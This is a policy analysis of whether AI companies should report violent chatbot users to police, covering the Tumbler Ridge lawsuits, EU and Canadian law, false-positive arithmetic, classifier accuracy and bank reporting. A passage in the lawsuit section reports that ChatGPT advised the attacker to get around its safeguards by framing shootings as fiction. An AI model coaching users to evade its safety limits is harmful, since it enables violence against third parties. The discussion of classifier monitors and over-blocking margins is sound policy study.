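In 2015, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr introduced a bill that would have required technology companies to report terrorist activity they learned of on their services, but it did not become law. More recent state laws on chatbots have a different purpose. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires safety protocols and referrals to crisis services (Owen and Hayes, 2026, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*). *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026) cites New York's law on AI companions as another example of this approach. Neither law requires companies to tell the police about a threat.

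The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are therefore relying largely on negligence, the general law of carelessness. On September 2, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI in federal court in California. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported that they allege the company knew the attacker was planning violence and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI was to blame for the new suits because it walked away from mediation.

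British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI on September 21. The province wants the company to pay its recovery costs, including the cost of replacing the school, which is being demolished. It is also seeking an order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Such an order could place OpenAI under many of the requirements that a reporting statute would apply to all companies.

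By November, OpenAI faced 41 suits. On November 18, OpenAI and Sam Altman asked the court to dismiss them all, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). They argue that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

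American negligence law usually does not require one person to protect another from a third unless there is a special relationship between them. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had such a relationship. California law requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and he says ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

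This answers the claim that the existing rule covers OpenAI, but it leaves open whether a court should create a similar duty for AI companies. Stacey's comparison is weak for the many conversations that no employee reads, but it is stronger here because, according to the plaintiffs, two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold.

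A duty that began only when an employee read a conversation would give companies a reason to have staff read less flagged material, since every conversation they opened could become the basis of a lawsuit. *Wilson*, by contrast, gives companies a reason to have staff read it. A duty that also covered unread flags would avoid this conflict, but it could make companies liable for the output of software that is often wrong.

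The First Amendment argument seems better suited to claims about what ChatGPT wrote than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. The magazine Mother Jones reported, according to The Canadian Press, that ChatGPT advised the attacker on getting around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. Judge Corley said a central issue in the cases is how the chatbot responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The plaintiffs might win because of those responses without establishing any duty to report users.

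The parties also disagree about where the cases should be heard. OpenAI had argued that British Columbia was more appropriate. The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could limit some families' compensation to little more than funeral expenses. A California judgment against OpenAI would also put pressure on the other AI companies based there.

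On December 8, Judge Corley ordered the release of the logs, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, which the parties must discuss further. She did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons for secrecy, but the RCMP had not asked to seal the logs, and the province opposed sealing them. The judge also noted that press coverage had already made many of the messages public. The attacker is dead and could not object, but the ruling shows that conversations a company keeps for safety reasons can later become public evidence.

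Lawsuits are a poor way to find the right threshold for reporting. If a company doesn't report a user who then kills someone, the victim's family has an obvious claim against the company, and a jury will judge the warning signs knowing about the killing. A user whom the company reported by mistake has less recourse. If the Stored Communications Act applies, it bars suits over disclosures that it authorizes. A company facing both risks would probably report more people, and might do so even if it expected to win most of the lawsuits.

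### European law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for sharing personal data. The company can rely on the need to protect someone's vital interests or, in many cases, on its own legitimate interests. The regulation's preamble counts telling the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security as a legitimate interest. The company must still share only what is necessary, and information about health or sexuality receives extra protection. A report about one specific threat would probably be easier to defend than the constant analysis of everyone's chats that led to it.

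The EU's Digital Services Act goes further. Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The crime need only be likely, so the duty can arise well before a threat is imminent. Like the American law on child sexual abuse material, the Act imposes no general duty to search for such information, and Article 8 forbids governments from imposing one.

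The EU's reporting duty covers companies that store information at a user's request. A private exchange with a chatbot is not an obvious example, so it is unclear how far the duty applies to chatbots. But the EU has shown that a legislature can require companies to report threats they know about without requiring them to search for more.

### Canada's privacy law and Bill C-34

Canadian privacy law would probably not have prevented a report about a genuine emergency. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens an individual's life, health or security. If the person the information is about is alive, the company must tell them in writing without delay. A wrongly reported user is therefore entitled to notice, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic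 promises for its own referrals. A separate clause lets a company inform a government institution about a suspected breach of the law without the same duty to notify.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would add duties for chatbot services but would not require them to notify the police. The government introduced it on June 10, 2026. Under section 51, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human.

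This is a sensible response to despair, but its effect on a planned attack is less clear. Someone who wants to be talked out of violence may welcome the referral, but someone who has made up their mind can close the window, having learned which kind of sentence triggers the interruption. The referral would also give potential victims no warning.

The duty would also require continuous automated analysis, since a service cannot interrupt a dangerous conversation it has not recognized. Geist stresses in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that Canada's previous online harms bill, C-63, exempted private messaging and generally did not require companies to search for harmful content. C-34 keeps the exemption for private messaging features, but its section on emergencies applies to chatbot exchanges that are just as private, although it does not require a person to read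 them.

C-34 would require each company to file a digital safety plan describing the criteria and processes, "if any," that it uses to decide whether to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury. The plan would also have to give the number of notifications. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* reproduces this wording from the part on social media and says that the chatbot provisions appear to copy it. In the social media version, companies must tell the regulator which police forces they notified and in what circumstances, but must leave the circumstances out of the public plan.

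Section 52 would allow the government to prescribe further measures for the same emergencies by regulation. It does not mention the police, and whether such regulations could require companies to notify them is debatable. The bill provides for a review after five years that would recommend whether to create such a duty, which suggests that its drafters did not intend to settle the question by regulation.

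The bill would probably cover the main chatbots. It defines a chatbot service partly by whether the system can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and Geist thinks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would qualify. Regulations would still have to set the number of users at which the law applies. A new Digital Safety Commission would audit services and order them to comply (Government of Canada, 2026). Fines for offenses could reach 5 percent of a company's gross global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater (Torys, *Bill C-34*, 2026).

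Penalties this large could lead companies to report more than the bill requires. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece, argues that unclear duties and administrative penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue would push companies to avoid any risk of breaking the rules. Calling the police would not be enough to comply with section 51, so any pressure to report is indirect. But a company that had detected a threat and interrupted the conversation might find it hard to explain afterwards why it had done nothing more.

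As of December 5, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on C-34 and expected to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, but the bill must still pass the House and the Senate. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reports that a Conservative member of Parliament, citing government estimates, said the regulator would take 12 to 18 months or more to start work after that.

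### Should reporting be compulsory?

The Canadian case for compulsory reporting is partly about who should decide when to contact the police. Eby has called for national rules on when AI companies must do so, and he considers it unacceptable for them to make that decision alone. The families' lawsuits rest on a similar complaint, that people inside OpenAI saw the danger and their superiors had the power to ignore them. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, reportedly discussed a different arrangement with Altman, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to involve the police. That would take the decision away from the company, but it would also let another group of people read private conversations before anyone had established that a threat was real.

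Giansante makes the fullest argument for a legal duty to report in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*. The article was published on the website of CIPPIC, an internet policy clinic at the University of Ottawa, but gives her own view and not necessarily the clinic's. She points out that banks must report suspected money laundering and that health professionals have duties when a patient poses a serious threat. AI companies set their own thresholds for reporting and face no consequences when they get them wrong, so she expects them to favor inaction.

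Her point about accountability is sound, but her prediction about incentives looks weaker than it did when she wrote in May. OpenAI later made more than 200 violence-related referrals in a single quarter, though no statute required them. Bad publicity and the threat of damages can evidently lead a company to make many referrals. They cannot ensure that it reports the right people, and neither would a law that punished only missed threats.

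In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist opposes a reporting mandate. He argues that low standards for reporting would expose users to police investigations over private writing and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He also doubts that the duty would stay limited to chatbots, since companies also handle emails, text messages and stored documents. In 2021, the Canadian government floated mandatory monitoring and rapid police reporting for online platforms, and critics warned that companies would report too much lawful expression. The government later dropped the approach.

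A legislature can limit a duty to one kind of service, as C-34 does with its other rules, though the fear about email is reasonable as a warning about precedent. His concern about low standards is harder to answer, because a statute that copied OpenAI's stricter old rule would probably have changed little in the Tumbler Ridge case.

Geist would start by requiring companies to publish their criteria and the number of reports they make. If their standards proved too strict, the government could then develop uniform ones. C-34 largely follows this plan. Publication alone would probably not have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI could have disclosed its threshold, applied it faithfully and still made no report. But publication would have given the government a chance to object to the threshold before the attack.

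Owen and Hayes, of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, share the worry about privacy and add that reporting is a last resort that begins only once harm is imminent. They would rather regulate the design of chatbots and how companies assess risk. However, when reporting begins depends on the threshold for it, and a lower threshold would allow reports well before an attack.

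They accept that OpenAI's fear of harming young people through "over-enforcement" is partly reasonable, but they do not think the company should decide alone how to weigh that harm. They want a regulator to oversee the thresholds, and in February they proposed extending the old online harms framework to chatbots. Geist opposed that extension because it would weaken the framework's protections for private communications. Both they and Geist want outsiders to be able to see how companies decide.

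If C-34 passes, its five-year review will have to assess whether more reporting would help. The published plans would show how many times companies notified the police, and the regulator would know more about the circumstances. But the provisions on police notifications do not require companies to say how many of the people they reported turned out to be harmless, and the companies often would not know. Unless Parliament also arranges for the police to record what they found, it could have little idea by the time of the review how many reports were mistakes.

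## How many flagged users are innocent?

Most flagged users are probably innocent, unless the flags are extraordinarily selective. Very few chatbot users plan to kill anyone, so even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false flags than true ones. Outsiders cannot calculate the share of flagged users who are innocent at OpenAI or Anthropic, but they can work out how accurate the companies' systems would have to be for most flags to be correct, and compare that with the accuracy of other classifiers and trained assessors.

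### Why a rare danger produces so many false flags

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged users who are truly dangerous, depends on three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of all users who are dangerous. The sensitivity, s, is the share of dangerous users whom the system flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless users whom it flags. Dangerous users with a flag therefore make up s × b of all users, and harmless users with a flag make up f × (1 − b). Dividing the dangerous ones by the total gives:

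PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

In an invented example, a service has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 plan violence in a given year. Its classifier flags 90 percent of the planners and 0.1 percent of everyone else. That produces 900 true flags and about 1 million false ones, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 is planning violence. The company could still truthfully advertise that the classifier is right for about 99.9 percent of users.

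*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime before trial. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. The odds that a flagged user is dangerous equal the odds before the flag multiplied by this ratio. In the example the ratio is 900, which raises the odds from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,100. For half of the flags to be correct, the ratio would have to be about 1 million.

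Pollanen proves that this limit applies to any way of sorting people into two groups, including human judgment. Rescaling a classifier's scores doesn't help, because the users stay in the same order. If a company flags only the users with the highest scores, it will usually miss more of the planners.

Looking for patterns across many conversations, as OpenAI does, can add evidence, but it also creates more opportunities for coincidence. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks each person for 1,000 suspicious attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching. An innocent person's chance of matching 15 particular attributes is about 3 in 10^35. But a system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 would flag about 226 innocent people per million, or 226,000 on a service with 1 billion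 users.

The same arithmetic applies to banks looking for money launderers and governments screening air passengers. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) criticizes the EU's top court for failing to address the problem when it ruled on the collection of passenger records.

### Can human review remove the false flags?

Suppose the company in the example has people read every flagged conversation, and they pass on 90 percent of the true cases and 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves 810 planners and about 10,000 harmless users, so 7.5 percent of the remaining users are planners. A user who remains after review is about 80 times more likely to be a planner than a flagged user was before it. The reviewers have also dismissed 90 planners, and the classifier missed another 100.

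Nobody knows the real base rate, and the result depends heavily on it. With the same classifier and the same reviewers, the share of correct cases would be:

| Planners among 1 billion users | Correct after the classifier | Correct after human review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.009% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 45% |

The base rate also depends on whether the company counts everyone who sincerely fantasizes about violence, only those who plan it, or only the even smaller group who would carry it out.

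Adding a third stage, with another team reading the same text, would probably repeat many of the first team's mistakes. If the two teams' mistakes were unrelated, and the new team also passed 90 percent of the true cases and 1 percent of the false ones, 729 planners and about 100 harmless users would remain, and 88 percent of the cases would be correct. But the 10,000 harmless users who got through the first review did so mainly because what they wrote looks dangerous to a trained reader, and it will probably look dangerous to the next one too.

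Suppose that 9,000 of those 10,000 wrote something that nobody could tell apart from a real plan by reading it, and that the other 1,000 got through because a reviewer was careless. The new team catches nearly all of the careless mistakes. But because it can't tell the ambiguous conversations from the real plans, it passes 90 percent of both. About 8,100 harmless users and 729 planners remain. Planners' share of the cases rises only from 7.5 to 8.2 percent, and the company has missed another 81 planners.

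Anthropic found a similar effect in software. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined several filters that detect attempts to extract information about weapons. Pairing two separate language models that read the conversation brought only a modest improvement. Pairing one of them with a probe, which reads the internal activity of the chatbot's own model, worked much better. The probe's outputs were less correlated with the language model's, so each could catch more of what the other missed.

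A third stage is therefore most useful if it adds new information, such as the user's earlier chats or a police check on whether they have bought a gun. But these sources are also more intrusive, and in the example more than nine in ten of the people checked this way would be harmless.

The company could afford to pay people to read the flagged conversations. At five minutes per flag, a million flags would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 52 people reading 1,600 hours each. At half an hour per flag, which may be more realistic for a long conversation, the company would need about 310 people. The loss of privacy is harder to dismiss. Even at five minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 100 hours reading for every planner they passed on, almost all of it on the private conversations of people who were no danger to anyone.

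### How likely must the danger be to justify a referral?

A PPV of 7.5 percent sounds too low to justify calling the police, but that depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that a particular user is dangerous. Let B be the net benefit of referring someone who is, and C the harm of referring someone who is not. A referral has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. It does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

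p > C / (B + C)

If a correct referral does as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the company should refer only users who are more likely than not to be dangerous. If the good is 9 times the harm, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and if it is 99 times the harm, to 1 percent. In the example, referring everyone still flagged after human review is worthwhile if the good is more than about 12 times the harm. Sending every flag to the police without review would be worthwhile only if the good were more than about 1,100 times the harm.

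B is the harm that a referral prevents, which depends on whether the user would have attacked and whether the police can stop them. A massacre is surely more than 12 times as bad as a needless police visit, but that alone doesn't justify referring all of these users. Suppose that an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a mistaken referral, that one planner in ten would attack, and that the police could stop half of those attacks. B is then 50 times C, and the threshold is 2 percent. If the police could stop only one in 50, B would be twice C and the threshold would be 33 percent, and if they could stop none, no probability would be high enough to justify a referral.

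B is larger when a message contains something the police can check, as in the Florida case. Such details also make it more likely that the danger is real, which further strengthens the case for a referral. A vague threat made months before an attack gives the police less to check and is weaker evidence of danger.

C varies just as much. A phone call from a trained officer may do little harm, while an armed raid can be traumatic or even fatal. In the case where the police can stop half of the attacks, making a mistaken referral ten times as harmful would raise the threshold from 2 percent to 17 percent. Arresting or detaining someone requires much stronger evidence than talking to them. Under US federal law, a court may detain a defendant as dangerous only on "clear and convincing evidence", and Pollanen cites a survey in which federal judges put this standard at about 75 percent on average.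 A company that refers a user at 7.5 percent has to trust the police not to treat the referral as proof.

A gentler response can justify a lower threshold. *Between 988 and 911*, from the Social Science Research Council, summarizes a framework that would reserve referrals for credible, specific and imminent threats that a person has reviewed. For some users in crisis, 988, the American crisis line, would be a possible route to support. This makes sense under the formula as long as the crisis line does not send the police.

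The threshold applies to each case, not to a group's average. The 10,810 people who get through review in the example might include 1,000 who each have a 60 percent chance of being dangerous and 9,810 who each have a chance of about 2 percent. With a 10 percent threshold, the company should refer only the 1,000. It would then report 600 planners and 400 harmless users, and leave out 210 planners who looked no different from thousands of harmless people.

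An important weakness of the formula is that it accepts harm to an innocent person whenever the expected benefit to others is large enough. Many people would reject that, at least for severe harms, and courts generally don't lower the standard of proof just because a crime is terrible. The formula also treats B and C as fixed, although a large number of referrals would leave the police less time for each one. OpenAI makes roughly 800 violence-related referrals a year, far fewer than the 10,810 in the example, so its flags, its reviewers or both must be more selective. That doesn't show that a larger share of its referrals are correct, because greater selectivity may also have excluded many of the dangerous users.

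### How often do real classifiers flag harmless users?

The false-positive rate of 0.1 percent in the example is invented, but Anthropic has measured something comparable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained to block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training examples were ones a language model generated from written rules about what to allow and forbid. The prototype was very hard to get around, but it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai.

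An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked more than 95 percent of a set of automated attempts to get around it. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to a different set of rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74 percent. The error rate therefore depends on the rules, and it may differ for threats of violence.

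The successor that Cunningham and colleagues tested on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 flagged 0.05 percent of queries. A first stage that used little compute sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a more accurate second stage, which cleared nearly all of it. The 0.05 percent includes correct flags, so the false-positive rate cannot be much higher than that and may be lower. A rate of 0.05 percent is half the rate in the example, so the example looks pessimistic at first.

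However, the example counts users over a year, while Anthropic counted queries. Suppose each user sends 200 queries a year. If flags fell at random, a rate of 0.05 percent per query would flag 9.5 percent of users at least once, or 95 million people out of 1 billion. The real share would be lower, because the same chemists would trigger the filter repeatedly. A classifier with random errors would need an error rate of about 0.0005 percent per query, one hundredth of Anthropic's rate, to wrongly flag only 0.1 percent of these users in a year.

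Violence is also harder to filter than weapons information. Few people ask how to purify a nerve agent, and a filter can block the question whatever the reason for asking it. But millions of people write about killing in stories, arguments and accounts of the news, and the words that matter most, such as "I am going to do it," are ordinary ones. A filter for dangerous users therefore has to infer what someone intends to do, which is harder than recognizing forbidden information.

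*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) provides a little evidence about how well models recognize violent thoughts in chats. It compared a language model's labels with the majority view of human annotators on 20 items. The model found all eight items in which the annotators saw a user expressing violent thoughts, and wrongly flagged two of the other 12. Its precision, or PPV, was 80 percent, but that figure depends on violent thoughts being present in 40 percent of the items. With the same error rates on a service where one user in a million was dangerous, almost every flag would be false. Twenty items are far too few for a reliable error rate, and the annotators were judging what the text expressed, not whether anyone would act on it.

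Companies can also choose to accept more false positives. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says an August update reduced these diversions by about 85 percent. For cybersecurity, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests it would prefer to allow but blocks out of caution, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

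This is a reasonable use of the threshold formula. A person who gets an answer from a weaker model loses very little, so C is tiny and blocking a request makes sense even when danger is unlikely. The same margin would be indefensible if each flag led to a police visit. If a company uses the same flag to block requests and to select users for review, a classifier tuned to block freely will also fill the reviewers' queue with harmless people.

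### How well can trained people predict violence?

The example also assumes very accurate reviewers, who escalate 90 percent of planners and only 1 percent of harmless users, a likelihood ratio of 90. Research on violence prediction has found nothing close to that, although the people studied are very different from ordinary chatbot users.

The best-known review, by Seena Fazel and colleagues in the BMJ in 2012, pooled studies of almost 25,000 people whom professionals had assessed with structured tools. Many were prisoners or psychiatric patients. Among those whom tools for predicting violence rated as moderate or high risk, 41 percent went on to commit violence, while 91 percent of those rated as low risk did not. The tools were therefore much better at identifying safe people than dangerous ones.

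Fazel also worked on a newer review, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), which examined 50 studies of 36 tools in people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. The review pooled AUC results for four of the tools. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who becomes violent than to a random person who does not. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1, and the four tools scored between 0.64 and 0.72. Only nine of the 50 studies reported figures such as PPV, which ranged from 30 to 74 percent for violent reoffending. All but one of the 50 studies had a high risk of bias.

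A PPV of 30 percent or more would be excellent for an AI company, but the tools achieve it in large part because violence is relatively common among the people they assess. About 12 percent of patients leaving secure hospitals are convicted of another violent offense within two years. Pollanen shows how quickly PPV falls when violence is rarer, using Florida data on COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants. Its "high risk" label for violence had a likelihood ratio of 4.3 and was right 47 percent of the time in a population where 17.3 percent reoffended violently. At a base rate of 3 percent, it would be right 12 percent of the time.

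If the reviewers in the example were no better than COMPAS, they would pass on about 360 planners and 92,000 harmless users, and 0.4 percent of the cases would be correct instead of 7.5 percent. Reviewers would probably do better than that, because COMPAS predicts from a person's background, whereas a reviewer may be reading a plan with a date and a victim's name, which very few harmless people write. Reviewers can also throw out obvious mistakes, such as a recipe that mentions a butcher's knife. For the vaguer cases that remain, the discouraging results for trained assessors seem the better guide.

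Unlike a company reviewer, those assessors can also usually consult a criminal or medical record, and often they can interview the person. Researchers have tested the tools mostly on offenders and psychiatric patients who have been in the justice system, and less often on the general population, according to *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, the protocol for a review of AI in psychiatric risk assessment. Nobody has published a comparable test of people who judge strangers from their chats.

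### Why ban and appeal figures do not give the error rate

The closest thing to a public error count is the number of bans a company reverses. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals. The table compares these figures with those for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), early 2025 (Anthropic's August 2025 update) and early 2026 (Anthropic's newest update).

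| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

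The 3.3 percent figure for late 2025 and the newer figure of roughly one in ten cover only the few users who appealed, so neither measures the share of all bans that were mistakes. Anthropic also judges the appeals itself, and staff who misread a sarcastic message once may well misread it again.

The 0.12 percent is misleading in a different way, because reading it as the error rate assumes that every ban nobody appealed was correct. Suppose that 10 percent of the bans in late 2025, or 145,000, were mistakes. The published figures would be the same if nearly all of those people had opened another account or given up instead of appealing. If the successful appeals were all justified, at least 0.12 percent of bans were mistaken, but the figures put no useful upper limit on the share.

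Neither number is a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless users whom the company bans. Calculating that rate requires the total number of harmless users, which Anthropic's figures do not include. A company can have a low false-positive rate even if most of its bans are wrong. For example, if a service had 200 million harmless users and the company banned 1.45 million people, all of them harmless, its false-positive rate would be only about 0.7 percent.

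Bans grew almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals grew almost 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more willing to admit them, or reversed one large batch of wrongful bans. The totals cover bans of every kind, so even a perfect count of mistaken bans would be little help in estimating how many people flagged for violence are innocent. The table also omits users whose conversations reviewers read and dismissed.

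OpenAI has published less information that would help. Its report on 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act has a heading for accuracy and possible error rates, but the text there describes staff training and software improvements without giving an error rate for bans. OpenAI's later counts are also hard to interpret because, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company classed warnings as suspensions, and one piece of content can count as several actions.

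A company could measure the share of mistaken bans directly by having independent reviewers judge a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, without telling them the original reasons. A few thousand cases would give a fairly precise estimate. Measuring how many dangerous users the system misses would be far harder. If one unflagged user in 10 million were dangerous, a random sample of a million would probably contain none.

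### Who are the innocent users?

OpenAI acknowledges that people discuss violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons, and that the line between harmless and harmful uses can be subtle. Some cases are easy for a reviewer who can see the context. A student writing an essay may ask how the Columbine killers got their guns, and a moderator may paste in a threat to ask whether it is serious. After a mass shooting, many people will ask such questions at once, so false positives may surge when reviewers are most afraid of missing a real threat.

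Fiction is harder to judge because a reviewer can't safely dismiss everything labeled as a story. The Tumbler Ridge attacker reportedly learned from ChatGPT to present mass shootings as fictional. If reviewers stop accepting that label, novelists lose their easiest defense. Jokes and angry outbursts are difficult because people rarely label them. A man who writes "I'll kill my boss" after a bad day assumes he will be understood as he would be by a friend, but a friend could also judge by his tone of voice and 10 years of earlier complaints.

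The most troubling false positives may be victims of violence. A woman who asks how long it takes to pass out from choking may be planning to hurt someone, or trying to understand what her husband did to her. Someone who asks whether they could go to prison for stabbing an attacker may be living with that attacker. A mistaken police visit could reveal to a violent partner that the victim has been asking for help, which makes C much larger for her than for a student writing an essay.

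People in a mental health crisis may also write alarming things without being dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that around 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. On a service with 1 billion weekly users, that would be 700,000 people. If only one in 100 of them wrote about punishing an imagined persecutor, that would be 7,000 people, compared with the 1,000 planners in the example.

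Errors probably fall unevenly across languages. OpenAI said that its earlier moderation model had limited support for languages other than English. A new version in September 2024 scored 42 percent better in an internal test, and it did better in languages such as Spanish, Polish and Vietnamese than the old model had in English. This doesn't show that the new model treats all languages equally, because the comparison is with the old model's performance in English and a score for detecting harmful content isn't a false-positive rate. Slang, dialect and jokes that depend on local knowledge could still mislead both the software and a reviewer reading a translation.

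Error rates can differ between groups that are equally dangerous. In the Florida data, Pollanen found that COMPAS wrongly labeled 14.2 percent of Black defendants as high risk for violence, against 4.9 percent of white defendants. Pollanen's partial explanation is that heavily policed people accumulate more arrests and other recorded risk factors, even if they would never commit a violent crime. In a hypothetical example where two groups offend at the same rate, this effect alone produces a PPV of 64 percent in the less policed group and 11 percent in the other. The Florida figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

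Chat logs could have a similar bias without any police involvement. People who confide in a chatbot give the classifier more to flag than people who occasionally ask it for recipes. People who live with violence have more reason to write about it, and lonely people may have nobody else to tell. A system that adds up warning signs over months would tend to rate these users as more dangerous, even if they were no more likely to hurt anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic could check for this by comparing how often reviewers dismiss flags across languages and between heavy and light users, but neither has published such a comparison.

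## What do bank reports on suspicious customers show?

American banks have run a comparable system on a far larger scale since 1996. Their software monitors customers' accounts, their staff review what it flags, and the banks send the government confidential suspicious activity reports (SARs). Their experience gives some idea of what could happen if AI companies went from reporting hundreds of users a year to hundreds of thousands.

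### From alert to report

Suppose the owner of a small restaurant deposits $9,500 in cash every few days. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, her bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. A CTR is routine and implies no suspicion. But splitting up cash to avoid one is a crime called structuring, so the bank's software may well raise an alert. An analyst then looks at her account history and may ask her where the money comes from. If the restaurant takes in about $9,500 between trips to the bank, the analyst can close the alert.

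A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if at least $5,000 is involved and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a customer is evading the reporting rules. Other signs of crime can trigger the same duty. The bank generally has 30 days to file after detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, according to guidance from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2025). FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that hundreds of agencies can search. Casinos, brokers and money transmitters file SARs too.

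The bank may not tell her about the report, because the law forbids it to disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal that one exists. Disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from filing and endanger the people who file, according to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which four banking regulators also signed.

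Banks are also largely immune from lawsuits over these reports. Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(3), a customer cannot recover damages from a bank for reporting her or for failing to tell her about the report. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. The Eleventh Circuit required a good-faith suspicion in *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), but the Second Circuit rejected that requirement in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999).

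### How many reports do police use?

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Banks and credit unions filed roughly half of them. They filed 2.193 million in calendar year 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

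The best figures on how many alerts become reports come from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks that considers the rules outdated. It surveyed 19 of its members in 2018. *Getting to Effectiveness* found that these banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about four for every 100 alerts. The ratio is approximate, because several alerts can lead to one report and an employee can become suspicious without an alert, but analysts evidently dismissed most of the software's alerts.

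Reviewing so many alerts is expensive. The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion a year to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act and related rules. That works out at $3,750 per suspicious activity report (SAR), although the money also paid for other work, such as 5.2 million currency transaction reports. FinCEN estimated that one SAR takes 1.98 hours, while the Bank Policy Institute estimated 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*.

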